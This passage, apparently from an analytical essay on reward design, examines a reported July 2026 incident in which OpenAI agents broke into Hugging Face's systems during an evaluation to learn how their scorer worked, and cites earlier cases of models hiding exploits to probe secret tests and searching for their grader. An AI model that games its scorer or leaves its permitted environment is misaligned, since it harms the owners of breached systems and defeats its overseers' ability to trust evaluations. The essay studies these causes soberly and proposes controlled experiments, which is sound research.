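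Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training for long tasks, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control. It made these changes at the same time, so its account doesn't show how much was due to better training and how much to closer supervision. The link between persistence and risk also doesn't establish that a success-only reward made the model persistent. Such a reward would favour persistence, but long training tasks or instructions to keep working could have the same effect.

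### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated their behaviour and published its findings in August. The agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

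One might expect this from reward-seeking agents. An agent that doesn't know what earns a high score can benefit from finding out, and a reward based only on the score doesn't discourage it from looking outside its permitted environment. There are smaller precedents. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Some o3 snapshots also searched for the program that graded them.

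But we can't tell from the agents' interest in the scorer what caused it. The incident happened during an evaluation, so the behaviour must have come from earlier training, the instructions, the tools or some combination. The evaluation called for hacking, so breaking into a system was a more natural step than it would be for an airline agent. The environment also failed to contain the agents, which can be explained without reference to reward.

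METR's finding therefore supports the hypothesis that training had taught the agents to care about their scorer, but it doesn't show that a particular reward did so. Testing that would require training copies of the same model on the same tasks with different rewards. One copy could be rewarded only for success, while another could also be rewarded for reporting a blocked task and penalized for leaving the permitted systems. If the copies consistently differed in how often they tried to reach the scorer in the same securely isolated evaluation, that would be evidence that the reward was responsible.
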